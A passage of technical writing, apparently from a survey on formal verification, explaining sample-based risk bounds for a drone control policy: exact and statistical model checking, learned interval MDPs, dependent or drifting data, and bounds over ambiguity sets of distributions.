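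The same record would work for the drone's policy. As with Pick-to-Learn, a rerun on the listed models alone would repeat every step, provided that ties are broken in a fixed way and the step sizes and stopping rule don't depend on the other models. If the list also includes the model that sets the final threshold, the ascent is a preferent compression scheme, and the tight bound described earlier holds without assuming optimality or non-degeneracy. If 20 of the 200 models ended up on the list, the risk bound would be about 24%, practically the same as before. But a run of many thousands of steps may well involve more models than the 20 that tie at the end, and with 50 on the list the bound would be about 42%.

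Testing the finished policy on fresh models is simpler. If the engineer draws 200 new models and lowers λ to the worst result among them, the risk bound is 0.056, the same as for the existential method, but it now applies to a single policy. The engineer could also keep the threshold at 0.195. At the observed risk of 0.077, about 15 of the 200 new models would fall below it, and the binomial bound would be about 18%. That is better than 24.5% and doesn't depend on how the ascent behaved, but it requires twice as many models in total.

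Schnitzer and colleagues follow this approach, dividing the sampled models into a training set and a verification set. Their guarantee covers any policy, whether it comes from merged intervals or from reinforcement learning. Merging is less of a problem here because it is only used to find the policy. The engineer then evaluates that policy in each verification model separately, so the evaluation doesn't mix winds from different days.

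Schnitzer and colleagues' drone model is smaller, with 15 parameters and 4,096 states. After training a policy on 300 models, they use another 300 to certify that it reaches its goal safely with a probability of at least 0.71. With 99% confidence, at most 2.7% of new models fall short of this, and in a test on 1,000 further models, 0.3% did. The bound would have been 1.5% if they had known the verification models exactly. It is higher because they had to estimate those models from simulated flights, and it allows for errors in the estimates.

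## Checking each sampled model exactly or by simulation

To calculate a risk bound, the engineer needs a result from each sampled model, either a pass-or-fail verdict or a crash probability. If the engineer knows every transition probability in the model, a program can compute that result. Otherwise the engineer has to estimate it from simulated flights, and the risk bound must then allow for the chance that those flights are unrepresentative of the model, as well as the chance that the sampled models are unrepresentative of the weather.

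### Computing the crash probability

Once the engineer fixes the policy, each sampled MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which every state leads to the next with known probabilities. Write *x*ₛ for the probability that the drone crashes at some point after reaching state *s*. It is 1 if the drone has already crashed and 0 if it can no longer crash. In every other state,

xₛ = Σ P(s, s′) xₛ′, summed over the possible next states s′.

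For the rock face with *p* = 0.1%, we can solve these equations backwards from the last step. The crash probability is 0.1% with one step left, 0.1999% with two and 0.499% with all five. In most models the drone can return to earlier states, so PRISM and Storm have to solve all the equations together. They often use value iteration, which starts with rough values and applies the equations repeatedly until the values barely change.

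Stopping the computation when the values barely change can give arbitrarily wrong results, as Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) recall in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*. Suppose a hovering drone stays where it is with probability 0.999999 at each step, and otherwise is equally likely to hit the rock or land. It crashes in half of all flights. But the first update raises the estimate from 0 to only 0.00005%, and a program that stops when changes fall below 0.0001% would report that figure. Researchers have found sound stopping rules for many kinds of model.

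Exact model checking can handle a wide range of specifications, including deadlines, expected delivery times, tasks in a required order and requirements with no time limit. It can also find the best or worst policy for a model, which the existential guarantee requires. But it only works on a finite model with known probabilities. If the drone's position and speed vary continuously, the engineer first has to divide them into cells. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) note in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dividing each of three coordinates and three speeds into 100 intervals produces 10¹² cells.

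In *Sampling-Based Verification of CTMCs with Uncertain Rates*, Badings, Jansen and colleagues (2022) report computing times for continuous-time Markov chains (CTMCs), in which events such as infections or machine failures happen at random moments. They draw the rates of these events from a distribution. Storm took about 44 seconds for each sampled version of a factory model with 2.5 million states. For one reliability model, a single exact check took 15 minutes.

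One way to save time is to keep only the states that the system is reasonably likely to reach. Counting all the removed states as failures gives an upper bound on the failure probability, and counting none of them gives a lower bound. For an epidemic model, this cut the time for 100 samples from 49 minutes to 9, with a gap of less than 1% between the bounds.

These bounds are certain, so they use up none of β. If the drone's crash probability lies between 0.7% and 0.9% in some model, the model passes. If it lies between 0.8% and 1.3%, the engineer can compute it more precisely or count the model as a failure, since an extra failure only makes the risk bound more cautious. Imprecision weakens the guarantee more when the samples also determine what the engineer reports. Badings and colleagues' method draws a region around the sampled results and counts the samples that determine it, and when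 the results overlap, it has to count every sample that might matter. In one test with 100 samples, they could at first guarantee only that 2.1% of new results would fall in the region. After they computed 31 of the results more precisely, they could guarantee 74.7%.

### Simulating flights

Statistical model checking replaces the equations with simulated flights. It needs only a simulator and a fixed policy, and the number of flights depends on the precision required, not on the number of states in the model. Each flight either crashes or doesn't, so the Clopper-Pearson bound applies again, this time within one model. If γ, the probability that the bound for one model is false, is set to 10⁻⁴, then 917 flights without a crash are enough to conclude that the model meets the 1% limit.

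The number of flights needed rises steeply as the true crash probability approaches the 1% limit. If the true value is 0.5%, 917 flights will usually include several crashes, and the engineer needs about 11,000 flights to have a 99% chance of confirming that the probability is below the limit. At 0.9%, the engineer needs about 350,000. With exact model checking, distinguishing 0.9% from 1% is no harder than distinguishing 0.1% from 1%.

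Many simulation tools calculate their margins of error badly. Budde and colleagues find that some rely on approximations such as the textbook Wald interval, which shrinks to the single point zero if no flight crashes. If the true crash probability is 0.1%, about 90% of samples of 100 flights contain no crash, so the interval is wrong at least 90% of the time. Other tools use a valid bound that Masashi Okamoto proved in 1959, which needs far more runs than Clopper-Pearson when crashes are rare.

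A simulated flight also has to end, either at a deadline or, if there is none, when the simulator detects that the drone can no longer crash, for example because it has landed. If the specification is about reaching the goal, the engineer can stop every flight after a fixed number of steps and count unfinished flights as failures, which gives a valid lower bound on the success probability. This doesn't work for a limit on crashes, because an unfinished flight might have crashed later.

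### Learning an interval model

Learning an interval MDP makes fuller use of the simulated flights. The engineer counts how often the drone took action *a* in state *s*, and how often it then moved to *s*′. Dividing the second count by the first gives an estimate of the transition probability, and a confidence interval around the estimate allows for error. A model checker then computes the highest crash probability consistent with all the intervals. This makes it practical again to check specifications without a time limit, and the engineer can use the same counts to look for a better policy.

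The method still needs a finite set of states and some knowledge of which transitions are possible. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes either a known transition graph or a known minimum for the nonzero transition probabilities. If only the minimum is known, it allows for a transition between every pair of states under every action. For a drone with 4,096 states and six actions, that makes about 100 million possible transitions.

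The number of intervals matters because they all have to be correct at once. If the engineer divides γ = 10⁻⁴ equally among 86,912 known transitions, each interval may fail with a probability of only about one in a billion. At that level, the choice of interval makes a large difference. Suppose the wind pushed the drone off course in 10 of 10,000 attempts. Hoeffding's inequality, long the standard choice, gives an upper bound of 3.4% on the probability, whereas the Clopper-Pearson interval gives about 0.44%.

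Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, recommend such intervals and also use the structure of the model. If an action has only two possible outcomes, one interval is enough for both. If the drone can move within a group of states indefinitely and reach any of them with certainty, the probabilities within the group don't affect its best chance of eventually reaching the goal, so the engineer need not estimate them. Together these improvements reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of up to 100.

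Separate intervals ignore that the same wind affects many transitions. Where two transitions have the same formula, the engineer can pool their counts, which is called parameter tying. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) extends the idea to different formulas that share parameters. Suppose the drone drifts with probability *p* in the open and 2*p* near the ridge. If the data put the first probability between 0.1% and 0.3% and the second between 0.3% and 0.5%, then *p* must lie between 0.15% and 0.25%, which halves the interval for drift in the open. The worst case can no longer combine strong wind in one place with light wind in another.

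This requires knowing the formulas, and finding the best policy for the resulting model is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enlarge the set of possible models to a shape that is easier to handle, which keeps the guarantee valid but weakens it somewhat.

| Method | What it needs | What drives the cost | Specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model checking | Finite model, all probabilities known | Number of states and transitions | With or without a time limit, for a given, best or worst policy |
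| Learned interval MDP | Finite states, some knowledge of the transitions, simulated runs | Number of transitions to estimate, and runs for each | Mostly the same, but with a margin of error |
| Statistical model checking | A simulator and a fixed policy | Precision required, length of each run | Mainly those with a time limit |

### One flight in each of many models

Suppose an engineer draws 1,000 weather models, simulates one flight in each and counts the crashes. The flights are independent, so the Clopper-Pearson bound applies. It limits the chance that a single flight on a new day ends in a crash, averaged over all weather. That chance can be very different from the risk, which is the share of models in which the crash probability exceeds 1%.

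Suppose the drone crashes in 1% of flights in every weather model. Every model then meets the specification, so the risk is zero. Now suppose it always crashes in 1% of the models and never in the others, so the risk is 1%. With one flight per model, each flight has an independent 1% chance of crashing in both cases, so no statistical method can tell the cases apart. If the drone crashed in 1.01% of flights in every model, the data would hardly change, but the risk would be 100%.

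Two flights per model are enough to show a difference. Among 1,000 models, the engineer would expect about ten to crash in both flights if 1% of the models always crash, but only 0.1 if every model crashes in 1% of its flights.

The right question depends on how people will use the system. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) suggests that single runs suit one-off decisions such as a medical treatment, where even one failure is unacceptable. A robot that will work in the same warehouse for years can fail occasionally but mustn't perform badly there all the time, so the operator needs to know the share of warehouses in which it would consistently perform badly.

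Pooling also goes wrong if the engineer simulates many flights in a few models and treats them all as independent. Suppose again that 1% of models always fail, and the engineer simulates 1,000 flights in each of ten models, which represent only ten days. About 90% of the time, none of the ten is bad and all 10,000 flights succeed. With β = 10⁻⁵, the formula for independent flights would then give an upper bound of 0.12% on the crash probability, although the true average is 1%.

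One flight per model can still bound the risk if crashes are extremely rare. If the average crash probability is at most 0.01%, then at most 1% of models can have a crash probability above 1%, since otherwise the average would be higher. With β = 10⁻⁵, showing that the average is this low takes about 115,000 models with one flight each and no crashes. This is practical only when models are quick to sample and simulate and the policy hardly ever fails.

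### A bound for two layers of uncertainty

In the work on certifiably robust policies described earlier, Schnitzer and colleagues combine many models with many runs in each. The intervals they use to find a policy on the training models can come from methods without guarantees, because a poor estimate can make the policy worse but can't make the certificate false.

The policy is simulated in each of the N verification models, and the transition counts are used to compute intervals for the transition probabilities. These intervals define an interval MDP, which gives a worst-case success probability for the policy. With probability at least 1 − γ, the interval MDP contains the true model, and the worst-case value is then a lower bound on the true success probability. The lowest of the N values becomes the certified level.

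Schnitzer and colleagues use the Wilson score interval with continuity correction, which Budde and colleagues warn can miss the true probability too often at high confidence when that probability is near 0 or 1. With 10 drifts in 10,000 attempts and the one-in-a-billion standard above, the interval starts at about 0.017%. But if the true probability were just below that, about one in 100,000 runs of 10,000 attempts would produce ten or more drifts, far more than one in a billion. The error is harmless here because the wind is milder than the interval suggests, but it would matter for a rare event that helps the drone. The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the problem.

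The simplest proof of a combined guarantee would require all N lower bounds to be correct, but this becomes less likely as N grows. With γ = 10⁻⁴, all the bounds hold with probability 99% for 100 models, 97% for 300 and only 37% for 10,000. This proof could therefore give 99% overall confidence for at most 100 models, even though drawing more would improve the evidence about the weather.

Theorem 1 of Schnitzer and colleagues solves this by tolerating a few false bounds. Let *j* be the number tolerated. If at most *j* of the bounds are false, at least N − *j* models really do reach the certified level, because that level is no higher than any of the N bounds. At most *j* models fall short, and nobody needs to know which. The theorem then treats the problem like one with *j* discarded samples. Its risk bound is the ε that solves

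Σᵢ₌₀ʲ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β − P{more than j of the N bounds are false},

where the last probability comes from a binomial distribution in which each bound is false with probability γ. The right-hand side is what remains of β after allowing for too many false bounds. With 300 models and γ = 10⁻⁴, the chance of at least one false bound is about 3%, but the chance of two or more is only 0.04%. Tolerating a single false bound therefore leaves nearly all of a 1% budget for the sampling of the models.

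A second theorem lets the user raise the certified level by discarding the *k* models with the lowest results.

### What the experiments found

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on six problems, including the drone. They simulated up to a million trajectories in each model, with γ = 10⁻⁴ and an overall confidence of 99%. The drone's certified success probability of 0.71 was very close to the true worst value among its 300 verification models, 0.711. With that many trajectories, and with parameter tying, the intervals barely reduced performance.

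| Worst models discarded | Published risk bound for the drone | Share of 1,000 new models below the certified level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The four other problems with 300 verification models had the same risk bounds, because the bounds depend only on the number of models, γ, the confidence and the number of models discarded. Schnitzer and colleagues used 150 verification models for a communication protocol with 81,000 states, and the bound rose to 5.5%. The published bounds are slightly higher than the theorem requires. With no models discarded and one false bound tolerated, the equation gives about 2.2%.

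A more direct argument removes nearly all of the remaining cost. Treat the whole check of a model, including the simulated flights, as one test that the model passes if its lower bound reaches the required level. A model that really falls short fails this test with probability at least 1 − γ. If the risk is V, a randomly drawn model therefore fails with probability at least (1 − γ)V. The tests are independent, so the binomial bound from the acceptance test limits their failure probability to some ε, and it follows that

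V ≤ ε / (1 − γ).

With 300 passes and 99% confidence, the risk is at most 1.5%, which is almost the same limit as if the engineer knew every model exactly. The argument also works when the certified level is the lowest of the N bounds, provided the engineer simulates every model in the same way, so that the bounds are independent draws from one distribution. Discarding five models would raise the limit on the risk to 4.3%, and discarding ten would raise it to 6.6%.

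### Skipping the interval model

If the policy is fixed and simulation can handle the specification, the engineer doesn't need an interval model. In their 2026 work on multi-task learning, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues record only how well each run went and compute a lower bound for each model directly. They therefore don't have to divide γ among thousands of transitions, and the method also works for continuous systems.

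They compare the two approaches on a grid where a robot crosses one of two slippery bridges. With the same models and runs, the direct bounds are tighter, and the gap widens on a larger grid, where the interval method has more transitions to estimate. They also certify policies for simulated walking and running robots whose mass and size vary between models. In all their tests, the certified figures were below the success rates and scores they estimated from ten million further runs.

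But their formula for the risk is more conservative than necessary. It divides β among N + 1 possible numbers of correct bounds so that the user can choose the best one after seeing the data. With 200 models that all pass, 99% confidence and γ = 10⁻⁴, it gives a risk of about 7%, while the direct argument above gives 2.3%.

### More models or more flights

More flights per model give a sharper estimate of each crash probability, and more models reduce the risk bound. Suppose the engineer can afford ten million simulated flights, and the drone's true crash probability is 0.5% in every model. With β = 10⁻⁵ and γ = 1%, the direct argument gives these results for a 1% limit:

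| Models | Flights in each | Models that pass | Risk bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | About 12% | About 90% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | Nearly all | 1.2% if all pass |
| 100 | 100,000 | All | 11% |

In the first row, the policy is safe everywhere, but 1,000 flights are too few to show this in most models. In the last row, the engineer knows the crash probability on 100 days very precisely but knows little about other days. It is best to simulate just enough flights for a good model to pass reliably and use the rest of the budget for new models. A small pilot run on separate models can show roughly how many flights that takes.

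The engineer also has to choose γ. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues recommend a value of about β/N, which keeps false bounds rare across the whole set. The direct argument allows a much larger value, because γ affects the risk bound only through the divisor 1 − γ. Raising γ from 0.01% to 1% increases the risk bound by about a hundredth of its value and halves the number of crash-free flights needed to pass a model, from 917 to 459.

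This trade-off exists only if the engineer can repeat flights in the same weather. A real day may allow a few dozen flights before the wind changes, far too few to confirm a 1% limit for that day. An engineer with historical weather records can build a simulator for each recorded day and run as many flights as needed, but the results depend on how well each simulator reproduces that day's conditions.

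## What the bound assumes about how the models are sampled

The bounds described so far hold for every sampling distribution P. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) calls this property "distribution-free" and explains that the uncertain quantity need not follow a bell curve or stay within known limits. The acceptance test shows why, since its derivation depends on P only through the probability that a new model fails.

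However, the bound applies only if the new model comes from the same P. Suppose the engineer draws all 1,000 models from summer weather and the policy passes in each. With β = 10⁻⁵, the bound limits the share of bad summer days to 1.15%, and it would still hold if the policy were unsafe on every winter day. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) distinguishes the distribution that the data identify from the deployment distribution Q, and lists a new season, region or operating condition among the reasons the two differ. A larger ε can cover a limited difference between P and Q, but the engineer needs outside knowledge of how large that difference could be.

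### Independent draws

Suppose the engineer takes 1,000 wind readings during one storm and builds a model from each, and the policy passes in all of them. If the engineer chose the reading times at random, the bound is valid for another random moment in the same storm. But the readings cover only one day, so for other days N = 1, and the formula gives a risk bound of 99.999%.

Records of consecutive days are more informative than that, but less so than independent draws. If days at least ten apart are independent, the engineer can keep every tenth day, which leaves 100 models and a bound of 10.9%. In their 2021 overview, Campi and colleagues say the theory extends easily to this kind of assumption, called M-dependence, but they describe the general problem of dependent data as open.

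A weaker assumption is "mixing", meaning that the influence of one day on later days fades with time. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) builds on a technique Bin Yu developed in 1994, which divides the observations into nearly independent blocks and uses the number of blocks as the sample size. Suppose each day is either calm or windy, has a 75% chance of being the same type as the day before, and is otherwise unaffected by earlier days. The dependence between two days then halves with each extra day between them. If the engineer keeps every 25th day out of 1,000, treating the 40 kept days as independent adds less than one in a million to the probability that the bound is false. The risk bound is about 25%, which is cautious because the discarded days also contain some information.

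The engineer also has to know how quickly the dependence fades, so the result is no longer distribution-free. *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (2024) states this condition in terms of the mixing time, the time a Markov chain takes to approach its steady state. A three-year weather record can't show how long a change lasts if it happens once in twenty years.

Even if the mixing time is known, the bound applies only to a day drawn from the long-run distribution. If there is a storm today, tomorrow is not drawn from that distribution, and the probability that it violates the specification may be far higher than 1.15%.

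Campi and colleagues suggest using forecast errors, which are often only slightly correlated from day to day. The engineer could add each of 1,000 past errors to tomorrow's forecast and check the policy in the resulting models. The bound would then apply to tomorrow if the errors are independent and forecasts are as accurate in storms as in calm weather. The engineer could also cut the record each time the weather returns to a particular state, such as complete calm. If the weather is a Markov chain, the episodes between these moments are independent, and the bound limits the share of bad episodes instead of bad days.

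### Drift between testing and use

The weather in the valley may change over the years, and the drone may change as its rotors wear. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (2012) gives a standard way to describe this drift. The draws are independent, but each comes from its own distribution, and the aim is to perform well on the next distribution.

For a fixed policy, the acceptance test still gives useful information in this setting. If the risk on day *i* is *v*ᵢ, the probability that all N models pass is the product of the terms 1 − *v*ᵢ. This is at most (1 − *v̄*)ᴺ, where *v̄* is the average of the *v*ᵢ, so the 1.15% is a valid bound on the average risk over the tested days. If the risk rises by at most δ per day, the risk on the day after the last of *n* tested days is at most

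ε + δ(n + 1)/2.

Including older records therefore lowers ε but makes the data more out of date. If δ is 0.01 percentage points, 1,000 passes give a bound of about 6.1% for the next day. Using only the most recent 480 days gives 4.8%, so the engineer gets a tighter bound by ignoring more than half the data. The engineer should choose the number of days before seeing the results, and δ has to come from knowledge of the climate and the drone, because a run of passes doesn't show how fast the risk could be rising.

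*Finite sample learning of moving targets* (Vertovec, Margellos and Prandini, 2024) covers the case where P stays fixed but the correct answer for each sample changes. For example, the weather may follow the same distribution every year while worn rotors make the policy unsafe on more and more days. An algorithm learns from past results to predict whether the policy is safe on a given day. With high confidence, its prediction for the next day is wrong with probability at most 4μ + ε, where μ is an upper limit on how often past answers would differ from the current one, averaged over the sample.

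The theorem requires independent draws, a known class of possible answers with finite VC dimension, and known upper and lower limits on the average change, with the upper limit below 25%. If these limits are 0.5% and 0.1%, the error is at most 2% + ε, but a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁵ requires at least 6.1 million samples. The lower limit accounts for most of this number, through a step in the proof that uses Hoeffding's inequality. The theorem bounds the error in predicting which days are safe, which could help an operator decide when to keep the drone on the ground, but it doesn't bound the policy's own risk.

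Some methods handle faster or larger changes by adjusting as new data arrive. According to *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), their guarantees are weaker and asymptotic, meaning that they hold only in the long run. Such guarantees are of little use to an operator who needs to know whether the next flight is safe.

### Testing again after a failure

Suppose the policy fails in models 12 and 340, and the engineer repairs it by hand until it passes in all 1,000. The 1.15% bound no longer applies, because the repaired policy was chosen using the sampled models. The complexity bounds don't apply either, because manual repairs don't follow a fixed rule that could be rerun on fewer models. The engineer needs to sample new models to test the repaired policy.

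Even with new models, every test gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass by luck. If the number of attempts is not known in advance, the engineer can allow an error probability of β/(*j*(*j* + 1)) for attempt *j*. These probabilities add up to at most β, however many attempts there are. On the tenth attempt, 1,000 passes then give a bound of 1.6% instead of 1.15%. Most of the added work is in sampling and testing 1,000 new models for each attempt.

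Calafiore's *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) analyses an automated version of this process. Each round solves a convex scenario program on one set of models and tests the solution on a fresh set. If the solution fails on at most a fraction ε′ < ε of the fresh set, the procedure stops and returns it. Otherwise, the procedure repeats both steps with new models.

Let *a* be the probability that a round ends with an accepted solution, and *b* the probability that it ends with an accepted solution whose risk exceeds ε. The probability that the procedure eventually returns a bad solution is

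b + (1 − a)b + (1 − a)²b + … = b/a.

This total stays small even though the number of rounds is unlimited, as long as *b* is much smaller than *a*. In one of Calafiore's examples, an engineer adjusts 11 numbers and wants a risk of at most 0.5% with β = 10⁻¹². A single scenario program would need 10,440 models. The repetitive procedure uses 2,000 models for the design and 63,000 for the test, with ε′ = 0.35%. Over 100 runs, it took 1.27 rounds on average and never more than four. The average computing time was 224 seconds, compared with 2,790 for the single program, because checking a model takes much less computation than including it in an optimisation.

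The formula *b*/*a* holds only if every round starts from scratch. If the engineer uses the failures from one round to improve the next design, *a* and *b* change between rounds, and dividing β among the attempts is safer.

### When the policy changes its surroundings

A drone hardly affects the wind, but it can affect air traffic. Suppose the environment models include other aircraft, and the records show that the southern side of the valley is nearly empty. An engineer who sends a large delivery fleet there will make it crowded, and other operators may change their routes in response. Campi and colleagues mention a similar problem on roads, where many drivers follow the same route-planning software.

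Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, let the distribution of models depend on the policy in use. If the engineer samples models while the old policy is in use and chooses a new policy from them, the usual theorem bounds the new policy's risk in the surroundings that the old policy created. To extend the bound to the surroundings that the new policy creates, Zhu and Han assume, among other things, a limit on how much the distribution can change when the policy changes. For example, if the bound is 2.9% and the switch can raise the share of unsafe days by at most one percentage point, the risk after the switch is at most 3.9%.

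They also propose repeating the process of deploying a policy, sampling the surroundings it creates and choosing a new policy. Each round needs new draws, and their number has to grow slowly over time. The policies converge to one that is the best choice for the surroundings it creates if the problem is convex and the feedback is weak enough that any difference between two deployed policies leads to a smaller difference between the policies chosen next. With stronger feedback, they may not converge. For example, if every operator moves to whichever side of the valley was empty last month, the traffic can keep switching sides forever.

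A policy is performatively stable if it is the best response to the surroundings it helps create. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (2025) contrasts this with performative optimality, which also accounts for how the surroundings would change under other policies. For example, a fleet might settle on the southern route because it is better in current traffic, even though moving the whole fleet north would change the traffic and make everyone safer.

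Testing a fixed policy in the environment that results from deploying it avoids these conditions, because the ordinary acceptance test applies. But this exposes people to the policy before anyone has certified it. A trial with one drone would be less dangerous, but it wouldn't show how other operators respond to a thousand drones.

The policy can also affect what data the engineer sees. A drone that always flies south records the wind only on the southern side, so the engineer can't tell from its logs how a northern route would have fared. Campi and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an investor sees only the overall return of the portfolio they chose. Further learning then depends on the investor's own choices, which breaks the independence assumption. Campi and colleagues call for research on extending the theory to such cases.

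An opponent is an even more serious problem, because the bound shows that bad models are rare under P, but someone who wants the drone to crash may be able to find one and create the conditions it describes.

### Many copies in one world

A bound on the share of bad days doesn't show how many drones fail at once. Suppose the risk is exactly 1% and a company operates 1,000 drones with the same policy. If each drone flies in a different valley with independent weather, about ten will exceed the crash limit on a typical day, and the chance that more than 30 do is below one in a million. If all of them fly in the same valley, none exceeds the limit on 99% of days and all 1,000 exceed it on the remaining 1%. The average is ten drones a day in both cases.

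The company can address this by treating the whole valley and its 1,000 drones as one model and limiting the probability of losing more than a few drones in a day. The bound then covers joint losses, but it still allows the fleet to fail the requirement on a share ε of days. If ε is 1% and days are independent, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is 97%.

### What P means

Campi and Garatti (2008) allow two interpretations of P. It can be the actual probability of each case or describe how much importance the engineer attaches to each case. The mathematics is the same for both interpretations, but the risk bound means something different under each.

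If P gives actual frequencies, the 1.15% is a share of future days, and the engineer has to assume that these frequencies exist and stay the same. If storms account for only 2% of days, the bound allows the policy to be unsafe in up to 57% of storms.

An engineer who cares especially about storms can give them 20% of the weight in a simulator. The same 1,000 passes then show that the policy is unsafe in at most 5.7% of the storms the simulator generates. But the 1.15% is now a share of the total weight the engineer assigned, not a forecast of how many days will be bad. Another engineer could choose different weights and get a different bound for the same policy without either of them making a mistake.

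P can also represent beliefs about a single unknown world. Suppose the turbulence behind the ridge depends on a physical constant that nobody has measured accurately. The engineer starts with a prior distribution over its values and updates it with measurements to get a Bayesian posterior. Each draw from the posterior gives one possible version of the valley. If the policy passes in 1,000 independent draws, the posterior probability that it is unsafe in the real valley is at most 1.15%, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵.

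The 1.15% then describes the engineer's uncertainty, not how often bad days occur. There is only one real valley, and if the policy is unsafe there, it is unsafe on every flight by every drone. The β covers only the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample from the posterior, so a poor prior or a wrong model of turbulence can make the result misleading at any confidence level. The draws also may not be independent, since engineers often produce them by Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which each draw depends on the one before.

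More draws also achieve less when they come from a posterior. Each real day sampled is new evidence about the weather, while a draw from the posterior only reflects what the engineer already believes. A million passes would lower the bound to about 0.001% without teaching the engineer anything new about the valley, and a single good measurement of the turbulence might still change the posterior completely.

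## Bounds that hold for a whole set of sampling distributions

Suppose again that a fixed policy has passed in all 1,000 weather models drawn from P, so its risk under P is at most 1.15% with β = 10⁻⁵. The drone will fly in weather that follows a different distribution Q. The engineer doesn't know Q but can argue that it lies within a certain distance of P. The distributions within that distance form an ambiguity set, and the engineer wants a risk bound that holds for all of them.

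The engineer can get a bound that holds for every distribution Q in the set by correcting the bound for P. The correction depends on how we measure the distance between distributions, but it leaves β unchanged, because whenever the bound for P is true, the corrected bound is true for every Q in the set. The corrected bound therefore holds even if an opponent who has studied the policy picks the worst Q in the set.

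### Limits on how much probabilities can change

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. If it is at most ρ, we can apply this limit to the event that a new model is unsafe:

Q(unsafe) ≤ P(unsafe) + ρ ≤ ε + ρ.

With ρ = 0.05, the bound is 6.15%. More samples lower ε but not ρ, so the bound can't fall below 5%. A better proof wouldn't remove this limit, because as long as some unsafe weather exists, the set contains a Q that moves 5% of the probability from safe days to unsafe ones.

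A limit on ratios behaves differently. If no event is more than r times as likely under Q as under P, then

Q(unsafe) ≤ rε.

With r = 5, the bound is 5.75%, but it now shrinks about tenfold with ten times as many passes. To certify a risk of 1% under Q, the engineer must certify a risk of 0.2% under P, which takes 5,751 passes instead of 1,146.

Kullback-Leibler sets lie between these two. They contain every distribution Q whose relative entropy D(Q‖P), which also appears in the PAC-Bayes bounds, is at most κ. Reducing each model to "safe" or "unsafe" can't increase the relative entropy, so the bound is the largest *q* with D(*q*‖ε) ≤ κ, where D(*q*‖ε) is the relative entropy between two biased coins with probabilities *q* and ε. The bound falls slowly towards zero as N grows.

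| Ambiguity set | 1,000 passes | 10,000 passes | 100,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, ρ = 0.05 | 6.15% | 5.12% | 5.01% |
| Relative entropy, κ = 0.05 | 5.9% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Likelihood ratio, r = 5 | 5.75% | 0.58% | 0.06% |

The ratio limit is a strong assumption. If some kind of storm is impossible under P and merely rare under Q, r is infinite. Small differences also multiply across parameters. If 900 independent parameters each have a ratio of up to 1.01, the ratio for the whole model can reach 1.01⁹⁰⁰, or about 7,700.

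An engineer with a simulator can keep r finite by sampling from a wider distribution than the expected one. Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, derive r for normal distributions. Suppose the wind speed along the valley has a standard deviation of 2 m/s, and its mean may turn out 1 m/s higher than in the records. If the engineer samples from the recorded distribution, r is infinite, because the ratio keeps growing as the wind gets stronger. If the engineer samples with a standard deviation of 3 m/s instead, then

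r = (3/2) · exp(1² / (2(3² − 2²))) ≈ 1.66,

and 1,000 passes give a bound of 1.9% under Q. The drawback is that the policy has to pass on more days with extreme wind.

Heinlein and colleagues compare the distances on a set of 25 normal distributions, with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each distance, they find the central distribution that needs the smallest radius to cover all 25. They then calculate how low the risk must be under the central distribution to guarantee a risk of at most 1% under the others. They report limits of 0.49% for the likelihood ratio, 0.03% for the χ² distance, and 0 for relative entropy and total variation, which means that no violations are acceptable for those two.

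They also test the ratio bound on a simulated controller that plans two steps ahead for an object pushed by random disturbances. The controller plans with 1,000 disturbances drawn uniformly from a square, but the real ones fall only near the square's four corners, where they are four times as likely as the controller assumes. Scenario theory limits the average violation probability to 2/1,001, or 0.2%, under the uniform distribution, and r = 4 raises this limit to 0.8%. Over 800 repetitions of 40,000 simulated runs each, the measured average was slightly below the corrected limit and well above the uncorrected one, so the correction was necessary.

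### Shifts that move every model a little

Suppose a weather station records wind speeds to the nearest 0.1 m/s, and the real wind is always 0.05 m/s stronger than the record. The recorded and real distributions have no wind speed in common, so their total variation distance is 1 and r is infinite, although the extra 0.05 m/s hardly affects the drone.

The Wasserstein distance W takes account of how far apart the models themselves are. If we pair each day from P with a day from Q so that the pairs reproduce both distributions, W is the smallest average distance between paired days over all such pairings. For the weather station, W is 0.05 m/s.

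Pick a distance δ. If the day from Q is unsafe, then either its partner from P lies within δ of an unsafe model, or the two partners are more than δ apart. Since their average distance is W, they can be more than δ apart with probability at most W/δ (Markov's inequality). Therefore

Q(unsafe) ≤ P(within δ of unsafe) + W/δ.

The engineer can bound the first term with a stricter test, which a sampled model passes only if the policy is safe in every model within δ of it. Each independent draw still gives a single pass or fail, so the binomial bound applies as before.

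In the rock-face example, the policy is safe when *p*, the probability of hitting the rock at each step, is at most about 0.2%. With δ = 0.1 percentage points, a sampled day passes only if *p* is at most 0.1%. If all 1,000 days pass and W is 0.005 percentage points, the risk under Q is at most 1.15% + 5% = 6.15%. If the engineer knows that no single day shifts by more than δ, the 5% term drops out and the bound is 1.15%.

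A larger δ shrinks the remainder but makes the test harder to pass. At δ = 0.15 percentage points, the remainder is 3.3%. But if ten of the 1,000 days fail the stricter test, the first term rises to 3.1% and the total is 6.4%, slightly worse than before.

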